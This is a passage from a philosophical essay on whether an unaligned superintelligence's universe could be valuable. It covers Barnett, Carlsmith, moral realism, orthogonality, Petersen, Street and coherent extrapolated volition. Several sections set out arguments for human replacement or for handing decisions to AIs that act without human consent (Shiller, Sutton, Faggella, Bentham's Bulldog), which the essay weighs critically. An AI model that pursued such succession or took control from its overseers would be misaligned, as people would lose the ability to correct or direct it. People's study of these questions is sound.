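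Barnett's first premise is that this view does not favour some beings over others. Aligning an AI changes its preferences, but the AI will try to satisfy its preferences whether or not it is aligned. Alignment therefore increases total welfare only if it leads to more beings with good lives, or to better lives. It might do so because aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings.

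Barnett sees little reason to believe that alignment makes an AI more likely to be conscious. A strange goal doesn't rule out consciousness. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems no more worthy to him than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and satisfying either could please a conscious being. He can imagine a civilisation of paperclip makers who enjoy their work.

Barnett also doesn't think humans are strongly moved to maximise the good. Few are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, which they are doing less and less, they rarely express a wish to add conscious beings to the world. He thinks people most often create conscious creatures to use them, as when farmers raise animals for meat. Most people also want to keep wild habitats natural, whereas a utilitarian might cover them with data centres running huge numbers of happy minds.

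Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper. An economy run by unaligned AIs would face much the same costs, so we have little reason to expect more conscious workers in either economy.

In his final premise, Barnett expects developers to train unaligned AIs largely on human writing, so the AIs will probably pick up human concepts of what is valuable, even if they do not weigh them as we do. They might share our interest in happiness but not our attachment to untouched nature. He concludes that alignment has very uncertain value for a total utilitarian, and may be roughly neutral. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful by that standard at more than 30%, and perhaps more than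 40%.

Barnett cares a great deal about people alive now, supports alignment work for their sake, and does not think killing everyone would be acceptable. He also uses "unaligned" to mean something much milder than a paperclip maximiser. He compares such AIs to employees, who he says do not share all their employer's preferences but are mostly cooperative and fit into the surrounding culture. He expects ordinary commercial training to produce AIs like this even if every alignment researcher stopped work. Someone who expects a single ruthless optimiser could agree with much of his reasoning and still reject his conclusion, because they have a different kind of AI in mind.

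### Altruists, consumers and a lottery over values

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that most of the value in the future will come from people who deliberately try to create it. An AI that designs computer chips may have some pleasant experiences while working, but a computer built to run wonderful lives could produce far more value from the same energy. A small number of altruists could therefore create more value than everyone else combined.

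Suppose resources spent deliberately on good lives produce 1,000 times as much value as resources spent on anything else. If humans devote 1% of their resources to good lives and use the rest for themselves, the total value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11. If AIs devote 0.1%, their total is about 2. The human total is more than five times as large, although the shares devoted to good lives differ by only 0.9 percentage points. If deliberate spending produced no more value than other spending, both totals would be 1.

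Barnett objected that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons, so an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much value as one that gives the same experience to a stranger. Greenblatt agreed that the two experiences are equally valuable but thought selfish agents would create far fewer beings to have such experiences. There are about 10 billion humans, and however well they treat themselves, they can't use a galaxy's worth of energy on themselves. Barnett used the same fact to argue that if alignment leaves the world to a small and very rich human population, a vast population of poorer AIs might contain more welfare.

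Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to agree more as they reflect, and to end up closer to his own views than AIs would. He guessed that handing the future to other humans would reduce its value by a factor of 5 to 20, and that handing it to unaligned AI would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. Barnett, who doubts that reflection leads people to the same conclusions, asked why Greenblatt is willing to defer to other humans. If an AI would reach the same conclusions after reflection, it shouldn't matter that it isn't human.

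Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued for human control with a simple model. In the model, a mind with our moral concepts could hold any of a million sets of values, one of which is yours. Humans collectively hold 1,000 of these sets, including yours, so an AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. However many sets it draws, the expected weight on yours is 1/1,000,000, so you do a thousand times better with the aligned AI.

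The factor of 1,000 depends on the draw being random. If there is a 50% chance that the AI absorbs the human mixture of values from its training and a 50% chance that it draws at random, the expected weight on your values is about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI is only twice as good. Barnett's claim about human data implies that the chance of absorbing human values is high, but the model doesn't show whether he is right.

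Barnett also pointed out that human values partly change with each new generation. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, and our grandchildren may not be either. Shah accepted that this could be bad but expected to have more in common with future humans than with AIs. He thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that an AI might lack any of these. Barnett thought the wish to create many good experiences was simple enough that many kinds of conscious minds might arrive at it.

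Other replies relied on Christiano's point about keeping options open, which is that humans could still create unaligned AIs later if such AIs turned out to be wonderful. Barnett answered that this option is valuable only if humans would use it well, and his argument gives reasons to doubt they would. This is a fair reply to anyone who cares only about total welfare. But most people also care about freedom, friendship or the survival of projects they love, and his argument does not show that unaligned AIs would do as well by those standards.

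### Tests of a worthy successor

Some writers go beyond comparing the two futures and argue that humans should make way for machines, or at least accept their replacement calmly. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we can make the future much better while sacrificing fairly little ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, and that we should then arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to beings whose lives are better than ours.

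Shiller judges successors by the quality of their lives. But his argument requires that designers can choose what their creations are like, and with a superintelligence they may not be able to. Someone could accept every step of the argument and conclude that we should work much harder on controlling AI before anyone considers replacing humanity.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks descent is what counts. He compares AIs with our descendants, whose values and ways of life would also become strange to us, even if no machine ever replaced them. He thinks people who can accept that kind of change should be able to accept AIs that grow out of our own civilisation. The comparison shows that it is inconsistent to fear such change only when machines cause it. But descent alone can't make a successor worthy, since humans would also have created the paperclip maximiser.

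Richard Sutton's argument is mostly a forecast of who will gain power, and it includes no test of whether they deserve it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed today's humans, and he encouraged people to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

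Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of intelligence, offers the most explicit test. He defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His main criteria are consciousness and an open-ended capacity to grow and develop new powers.

These tests give different results for the four imaginary universes. The identical blissful minds would satisfy Shiller if pleasure is all that makes a life good, but they would fail Faggella's test because they never develop. The theorem-provers keep developing, but they would fail the same test because they experience nothing. All four universes, including the one full of paperclips, would pass a test of descent if humans had built the machine that made them. Only the alien civilisation has a good chance of passing every test.

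*why i am not a successionist* rejects choosing a successor by its merits. It imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay distinguishes this from chimpanzee-like apes evolving into humans, and favours a future for our actual descendants even if it contains less objective value. It accepts that building a worthy AI would be worth trying if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Preferring our descendants seems reasonable from a narrow human standpoint, though it leaves open the possibility that the llamas' world might be better.

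### Respect for agents whose aims we don't share

Even if the universe an AI prefers is worthless, we might still owe the AI something. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that good people give some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it.

Carlsmith separates the fear that a paperclip maximiser might kill everyone and take what belongs to them from the fear that it might fill the future with paperclips. A utilitarian with enough power could also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms that could be producing pleasure. In Carlsmith's view, people are safe neighbours mostly because they respect one another's lives and property, and preferring better patterns of matter would not be enough to make them safe.

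To separate the fear of paperclips from the fear of murder, he imagines humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal society has no complaint against them, just as it has none against people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. A visitor who woke up on a planet of peaceful paperclip makers, where nobody suffered and nobody was very happy, should probably leave most of it alone, even with the power to rebuild it.

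Carlsmith then imagines that the community prospers. Its members work harder and cooperate better than other people, and everyone else becomes richer by trading with them. The community comes to control most of the future's resources by entirely fair means. Other people keep large, secure territories where they can live as they like, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He still considers it a very different wrong from an invasion, if it is a wrong at all, because distant galaxies do not belong to us. It would be more like losing a race to settle an uninhabited land. We could compete hard for the galaxies, but we would not have the same right to use violence that we have against someone trying to kill us.

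This tolerance has limits. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because it would have to count the preferences of sadists. He would not let people torture children in their own back gardens, and he would extend the same protection to digital minds. He is open to the idea that we can owe respect to an agent that isn't conscious, though he admits that this openness is unusual and that he has no precise account of where to draw the line.

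Carlsmith's argument also affects who should have a say in the future. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what the idealised values of all existing humans have in common. He included all of humanity, not just the programmers, for reasons such as fairness. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons could apply to AIs that already live among us and are moral patients. If having different values were enough to exclude these AIs, it would also exclude many humans.

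Carlsmith's point is about how we may treat an AI that wants a universe of paperclips. It doesn't make that universe any better, or make the AI a good successor. But it explains why someone might refuse to destroy a peaceful AI and still hope that it never controls a galaxy.

### Better than what?

Many of these disagreements depend on what would happen if the AI did not get what it wanted. Barnett complains that people treat extinction caused by AI like extinction caused by an asteroid, even though an asteroid might leave no civilisation behind and an unaligned AI would probably build one. By contrast, a critic of Christiano's argued that a worthless AI that spread through space would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, if valuable aliens could otherwise have lived in the places it took.

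Both can be right about the same AI. Suppose an empty universe scores 0, a human-run future scores 100, and an unaligned AI would make a universe that scores 1. Suppose also that if nothing from Earth settled the region, there would be a 10% chance that aliens would eventually fill it with a civilisation that scores 50. Leaving the region to chance then has an expected score of 5. The AI's universe is better than an empty one, worse than leaving room for the aliens, and far worse than a human future. The aliens barely affect Christiano's test, because they raise the score that a good successor must beat only from 90 to 90.5.

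*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* shows how quickly people's verdicts move. The discussion asks readers to choose between two disasters. In one, all life in the solar system, and presumably the universe, dies except for an intelligent AI that makes paperclips. In the other, the AI dies too. One commenter changed sides twice as the assumptions changed:

- If life might arise again by itself, he would destroy the AI, since it would probably prevent that.
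- If life could never arise naturally, he would keep the AI, because some error in its work might one day produce something worthwhile.
- If life could never arise by any route, he would destroy the AI again, to save the "cool things in the universe" from becoming paperclips.

Other commenters disagreed about the value of the AI's own life. One thought it better than nothing because the AI would satisfy desires, learn and achieve things, which several theories of welfare count as good. Someone replied that it could also have desires it could never satisfy, such as a wish for paperclips in universes it couldn't reach. Another reader found a life obsessed with paperclips as repugnant as that of a cow that wants to be eaten, and judged it not worth living. A critic compared this judgment to refusing to buy a friend strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate.

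Even people who see some value in the AI may see very little. One commenter imagined two lifeless planets, one with copies of every museum and library on Earth buried where nobody will ever find them. Another said he would choose the planet with the libraries if the choice were free, but would not pay five dollars for it. A third was tempted to deny that the AI had any value, because otherwise someone might argue that enough paperclip makers would outweigh a small number of humans.

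Forethought argues that a human-run future will probably fall far short of what is possible and that its values will drift a long way from ours, so the outcome of handing control to AIs that pursue the good need only be better than that. Humans and AIs could also divide the universe, with current human values governing the space around us and AIs devoting distant regions to producing as much value as possible. This would suit many people who want both a human future and a good universe, but it requires AIs that actually pursue the good and will keep to the agreement.

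Christiano was willing to grant that a universe of paperclips is better than extinction, but he thought this changed little unless such a universe was very much better. Even if paperclips were worth half as much as a flourishing human future, losing the other half would be nearly as serious as losing everything.

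## The case that value is objective and a superintelligence may see it better than we do

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith disagree about what an unaligned AI would build, but they all judge the result by values that humans hold or would hold after reflection. Moral realists think those values could be mistaken. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street defines realism as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. An antirealist can also say that someone is wrong about what is good, because more thought might change their mind. But a realist can add that all of humanity might reflect as carefully as possible and still be wrong.

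If value is objective, as realists hold, our reaction to a strange universe is evidence of how good it is, but a better judge might overrule us. Similarly, someone's feeling that a room is warm is evidence about its temperature, but a good thermometer is better evidence. Suppose humans thought hard about the universe of unconscious theorem-provers and found it worthless, while a superintelligence that had studied ethics for the equivalent of a million years found it magnificent. The humans are right by definition if idealised human values are the standard and they have reflected well enough to know them. But if value is objective, we have to ask which judge is more reliable.

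How much weight a superintelligence's opinion about value deserves depends on its reliability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which seem equally likely beforehand. Humans get such questions right 70% of the time, the machine 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with a probability of about 89% (0.95 × 0.3 against 0.05 × 0.7). But if the machine is right only half the time, its opinion carries no information, and the humans are still right 70% of the time. Realism therefore gives us a reason to listen to a superintelligence only if we have grounds for thinking it a good judge of value, and nobody has a list of correct answers to test it on.

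In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of those who work on metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards realism. But realism alone doesn't imply that a superintelligence would make a good universe. The machine would also have to know what is good and want it.

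### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argued in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* that a mind that knew enough might pursue what is objectively valuable. He imagines a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann, which would know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor. If pleasure is objectively worth pursuing and paperclips are not, he expects it to discover that too, and to act on the discovery if it is fully rational. People can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but that doesn't show that one is likely, since they can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution. He put the probability of moral realism at about 85%, but after he weighed several objections, his confidence in the orthogonality thesis stayed near 50%.

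Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human without caring about their conclusions. If it wants only paperclips, it can reconsider that goal but has no motive to change it, since changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

Humans seem to be a counterexample, because they often revise what they want for its own sake. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That is hard to reconcile with people who starve themselves for a cause. His other suggestion, that human goals and reasoning may be intertwined in a way that an AI's are not, is more convincing. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, the system can become very good at earning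 almost any reward engineers choose. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could be used to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton suggests learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton bases this partly on the fact that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If responding to an ethical consideration includes caring about it, Dung's distinction does not rebut this suggestion, and we would need evidence about how machines learn.

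Others try to link knowing what is right to wanting to do it through the meaning of moral judgement. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Olle Häggström argued that if internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that a mind can know, a superintelligence would know them and so want to act on them. In the 2020 survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view.

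Dung thinks this argument misreads internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no pull to follow any of it. They say only that she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to follow it, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

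His reply also limits what we could learn from the universe a machine builds. That universe is evidence about value only if the machine acts on its moral beliefs. If it knows what is good but doesn't care, we would learn more by asking it what it thinks.

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent kinder: kindness might be useful to it, it might have a lasting kind disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI that nobody had deliberately designed to be kind.

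### Petersen's route from paperclips to ethics

A machine might come to want what is good even if it didn't start out wanting to be moral. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to show how this could happen even to a paperclip maximiser.

He begins by pointing out that the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot undecided. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether something is still a paperclip if all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, has been turned into more clips. No programmer could write down every answer in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

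But learning a final goal seems impossible, for a reason that Petersen traces to David Hume. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason depends on a deeper goal it already had. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that a machine could learn a final goal through coherence, as people do. People often start with a vague aim, such as being happy, and make it more precise by fitting it together with everything else they believe and want. Coherence can guide them because it has some content, but it is too formal to be a further goal. A machine whose goal both required and forbade very short paperclips, for instance, would have to revise that goal. Bostrom favours a similar method, in which a machine considers many possible goals, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and acts on the weighted average.

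Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. He knows that when the day comes he will be horrified and try to cancel, so he has to plot against his future self. Petersen considers this incoherent, although Street has argued that a stranger version of the man could be perfectly coherent. Petersen thinks a coherent planner treats its later selves as partners in a single project. Because software can copy, split and merge, a machine would find no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants, and would treat both as partners.

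Petersen then extends the project back to the machine's designers. The machine aims its descendants at its goals, just as its designers aimed it at theirs, so it would try to make its own goal fit what they intended. It could work out that they wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and would make useful ones. Even if a mad scientist built it to take revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, it would consider more than her goals, because she acquired them partly from other people and the machine would not sharply distinguish her goals from theirs. It would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

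He accepts that a coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering, seems possible, so he does not rely on coherence alone. His argument also depends on the machine's beliefs about how blurred the lines between agents are. He admits that engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, leaving the machine nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, roughly the chance that an argument with six independent steps is right if each step has an 82% chance of being right.

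The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one that derives the machine's goals from what its designers intended. A woman may understand exactly why her parents wanted her to take over the family farm and still not want it. Their wishes settle her aims only if she already aims to carry them out. Petersen's reasoning could work if engineers built a machine whose goal was "whatever we meant". But a machine whose training had given it the goal of making molecular squiggles would have no reason to consult anyone's intentions.

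Petersen's argument also doesn't need moral realism. The machine works with goals that creatures already have, so at best it would find something like humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. A realist could object that all those goals might be mistaken.

### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay Forethought published in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should build AIs that look for moral truth and let them act on it. He thinks it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world, and he does not assume that intelligence makes an AI good. Before people hand over most high-stakes decisions, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and are good at philosophy. The AIs should also be far more intelligent than people, be willing to keep revising their values, have stable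 preferences that change only for good reasons, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

These AIs would follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise pursue a compromise among the views that humans would hold after reflection. In his example, half of humanity ends up with one theory of population ethics, 30% with another and 20% with a third, and the AI decides as a parliament would if its seats were divided in those proportions. He quotes with approval a similar policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics" if there is one, and otherwise according to a consensus that would grow out of human moral traditions.

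His main argument is that AIs could make much better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. He also thinks an enormous amount of value depends on getting those decisions right. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of a world shaped by the right values, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, or less than 1% of the possible value.

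Two theories of population ethics show why he thinks the gaps could be so large. Totalism values a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A totalist would score a world of a billion people, each with a welfare of 2, at plus 2 billion. On a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, each life falls 3 short, so the same world scores minus 3 billion. A civilisation that chose the wrong theory might therefore fill the galaxies with lives that make the universe worse than if it had left them empty.

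He considers letting humans decide with AI advice, but compares that to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People already tend to ignore moral conclusions they find inconvenient. He expects that most would carry on as before if an AI told them that wild animal suffering mattered enormously.

This creates a difficulty for his own plan, because people who would ignore an AI's moral advice have little reason to give it the power to act without their consent. He replies that people already hand the future to later generations, with whom they expect to disagree, and that the AIs' competence will create strong incentives to rely on them. Both may be true, but competence at running companies or armies is a reason to give an AI those jobs, not to let it decide how the galaxies should be used.

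### Whether people would want the result

The moral truth might be alien. Suppose careful AIs discovered that the best possible universe was full of identical blissful minds. Some people would accept this, because they want whatever is good. Others want particular things, such as friendship or old forests, and would still want them. Philosophers call the first attitude caring about the good *de dicto* and the second caring about it *de re*. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of an environmentalist who wants to preserve nature and doesn't much care whether some other aim is objectively better.

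One of his replies is that values will drift far from ours anyway unless somebody locks them in, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. Without deliberate effort, the values that last will be the ones that spread most efficiently, and these may be neither good nor familiar. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that human values will stay roughly as they are, but a weaker one to someone who minds how values change. A person might accept that her grandchildren will disagree with her, since they will have grown up among people she loves and argued with them, and still object to a result that an AI reached by itself.

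Another reply appeals to idealised values. If you would refuse a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. By the same reasoning, if your idealised self would care about what is objectively good, you have a reason to care about it now. But the drinker already wants to live, and the extra knowledge only tells him how. People who learned that friendship has no objective value would be expected to give up something they want for its own sake. The reply's proponent also defines a true moral claim as one that describes something you should care about, and for this purpose sets aside theories on which moral facts give nobody any deep reason to care. That may be a fair definition, but it doesn't show that any facts satisfy it.

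Dividing space between human and objective values would also spare people from having to choose between them. In his version of the deal, humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources. Common-sense morality is mostly about what happens near Earth, and most of the universe's resources are far away. Even if humans kept the entire Milky Way, the AIs would give up only about one galaxy in 20 billion.

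The deal works best if neither side minds much what the other does. Bentham's Bulldog admits that many people would be horrified if the best use of distant space were a vast number of lives barely worth living. He also accepts that serious moral errors might continue near Earth, but thinks the deal is worth making anyway. The loss from those errors would be small if value simply adds up across galaxies. But on some of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a single solar system's worth of misery is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. An AI that discovered that such a view was true might have to choose between acting on it and keeping the agreement.

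### Street's Darwinian dilemma

All of this assumes that humans or machines can find moral truths if there are any. Street argues that, if realism is true, evolution gives us a strong reason to doubt that they can.

Street first argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Nearly everyone thinks that survival is worth seeking, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour deserves a favour in return. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have run off cliffs and attacked their offspring, and so left few descendants. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, like those of a chimpanzee that grooms another in return for grooming, rather than finished moral beliefs. She thinks our considered judgements grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, we might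 see little wrong with a male killing another male's young.

A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, natural selection shaped our values without regard to the truth, and Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by extraordinary coincidence. In that case, it is much more likely that most of our moral beliefs are false.

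Street argues that if natural selection distorted all our moral beliefs, careful reflection would not correct them. People can test a moral belief only against their other moral beliefs, together with ordinary facts, and those other moral beliefs would be distorted too.

Suppose instead that there is a relation, because seeing what is truly valuable helped our ancestors to survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival explains the evidence better. People who believe they should return favours are more likely to cooperate, and cooperation helped our ancestors to leave descendants whether or not the belief was true, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand from a hot surface. The rival explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolution tracked moral truth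 and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

The realist reply most relevant to AI is that evolution gave humans a general ability to reason, which they could apply to questions unrelated to survival. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog notes that nobody left more descendants by solving abstract puzzles in decision theory. Yet people seem to know many things they could never check, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the observable universe. If reason can give us that kind of knowledge, it might also help us discover moral truths.

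The comparison helps, but Street's point about contaminated tools still applies, because reasoning has to start from something. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, who defends moral knowledge, compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Each centre is a coherent view, and reasoning leads a thinker along the strands towards one of them. Nothing distinguishes the true centre from the false ones, so a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web will become more coherent without getting nearer to the truth. The commenter believes that humans are moving towards the truth because they have good starting points, and that intelligence alone would not have been enough. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can also let people grasp deep truths that their earlier beliefs did not contain.

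Other realists accept that moral truth played no part in how evolution shaped our moral beliefs, but deny that this makes those beliefs true only by coincidence. Suppose that pain really is bad. Natural selection made animals dislike pain because it usually accompanies injury, so it is no coincidence that creatures that judge pain to be bad are right. Street would object that this assumes a moral truth in order to show that we can know one. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a moral claim of this kind is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced. Another common reply, set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if Street's argument refutes realism about what we have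 reason to do, it also refutes realism about what we have reason to believe. People who give this reply find the second conclusion absurd, because they think that what we have reason to believe cannot depend on our attitudes.

A superintelligence might not escape the problem. Natural selection would not have shaped it directly, but its makers' training would have. If it learned its moral ideas from human writing, it would have inherited any distortions in that writing. If its values came from some other reward, they would have no obvious connection to moral truth either. It could still correct errors that humans can identify but find hard to avoid, such as caring too little about a disaster because they can't picture its size. Street and the realists disagree about whether it could correct an error in the moral starting points.

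If Street is right to reject realism, a superintelligence might still know better than we do what our idealised values are. It could then correct our beliefs about those values, but it could not show that the values as a whole were mistaken.

### How anyone could check

An AI might claim to have found the moral truth when it had only reached a conclusion that suited its training. Bentham's Bulldog says we could tell by asking the AI, once we have good evidence that it is skilled at philosophy. He thinks an AI able to discover what the moral truths are could also discover whether there are any.

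If we could judge an AI's skill at moral questions only by whether its answers were true, we would need to know the answers before we could test it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes tests that try to avoid this problem. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

People can often recognise good philosophy that they could not have written, so one proposal is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade a slightly better generation, and so on. This process fails if evaluators ever mistake persuasiveness for truth, and the risk grows with each round. If each round has a 95% chance of selecting AIs that really are better, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%.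 Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the essay's author for the Forethought podcast, also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Reasoning might also keep improving without leading to one answer, since the ideal utilitarian, who adds up welfare, may be no better a philosopher than the ideal Kantian, who starts from duties.

A plan from Carl Shulman does more to avoid circularity. Engineers would build many superintelligences that reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition, for instance, and others giving more weight to simplicity. They would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the moral questions to whichever did best. The evidence of skill would then come entirely from outside philosophy.

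Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the plan still has a gap. Good reasoning in science may differ from good reasoning in ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two AIs could make identical predictions about every experiment and still disagree about whether theorems matter when nobody enjoys them, and no test in physics would tell us which to believe.

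He also suggests looking for agreement among different AIs. Such agreement is good evidence if the AIs reached their views independently, but AIs that learned from the same human writing may repeat the same human mistake. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", or understand how philosophical reasoning finds truth, before they can trust AIs with such questions.

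The alien answers that make the exercise worthwhile are also the hardest to check. If evaluators reject every conclusion that seems weird to them, they will select AIs that repeat roughly what humans already believe, and the podcast discussion raised the danger that this could lock in something mediocre. If they accept weird conclusions, they need some way other than their own reaction to tell a discovery from an error. One reader of *Can AI do philosophy?* predicted that a superintelligence will tell us moral realism is false and that philosophers such as the essay's author will refuse to believe it.

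So asking a well-tested AI isn't strictly circular, but the tests are much better evidence of its general skill than of its moral starting points. Suppose there is an even chance that a machine's 95% record in science carries over to ethics, and otherwise it does no better there than a coin toss. When it disagrees with humans who are right 70% of the time, the probability that it is right is about 53%, compared with 89% if its record were certain to carry over. Bentham's Bulldog wants any early handoff to be reversible, perhaps through a legal process like a constitutional convention. People could then take back control of the law, but they could not restore a galaxy that the AI had already rebuilt.

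## The case that human standards give no verdict on very alien universes

Someone who doubts that value is objective might still judge an alien universe by humanity's idealised values. The sceptic replies that those values may not be definite enough to give a verdict. On this view, there are several ways to extend human values to such a universe, all equally faithful to the original values. They lead to different verdicts, and no further fact makes one of them correct. The question therefore has no answer to find, unlike the number of grains of sand on Boracay, which is definite but hard to count.

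The things people value usually come together. A woman who raises a child she wanted usually enjoys much of it, gets something she hoped for, does something difficult and loves someone. If her life is good, nobody needs to ask which of these makes it good. Tegmark worried that our concepts come from a very particular history, and this is one way that history could matter. A superintelligence can separate goods that we have almost always found together. The identical blissful minds have pleasure without achievement or friendship, while the theorem-provers have an achievement of sorts but no pleasure. People have rarely had to decide what each good is worth alone, so they may have no settled view for reflection to uncover.

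Some human goods may not apply to a very alien universe. *The Politics of the Self*, a philosophical essay, imagines creatures called Anchorites who never interact. Humans need shared norms because they have to live together, but the Anchorites have no use for them, and neither does a single vast theorem-proving computer. We could count the absence of a moral community as a defect in the computer's universe, or as no more a defect than a stone's lack of sight. Our dealings with one another give us no basis for choosing between these views.

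### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to define humanity's idealised values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed as the first goal to give a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky begins with an easy case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition.

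The case becomes harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is what a superintelligence's code should contain. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky expects that he would write different code in different possible futures. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these future Freds.

Yudkowsky describes three ways a volition can be hard to interpret. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, ranging from volitions they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is, for instance because it depends on a decision the person has not yet made. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't.

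Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. It includes only those wishes on which the extrapolation converges and people agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

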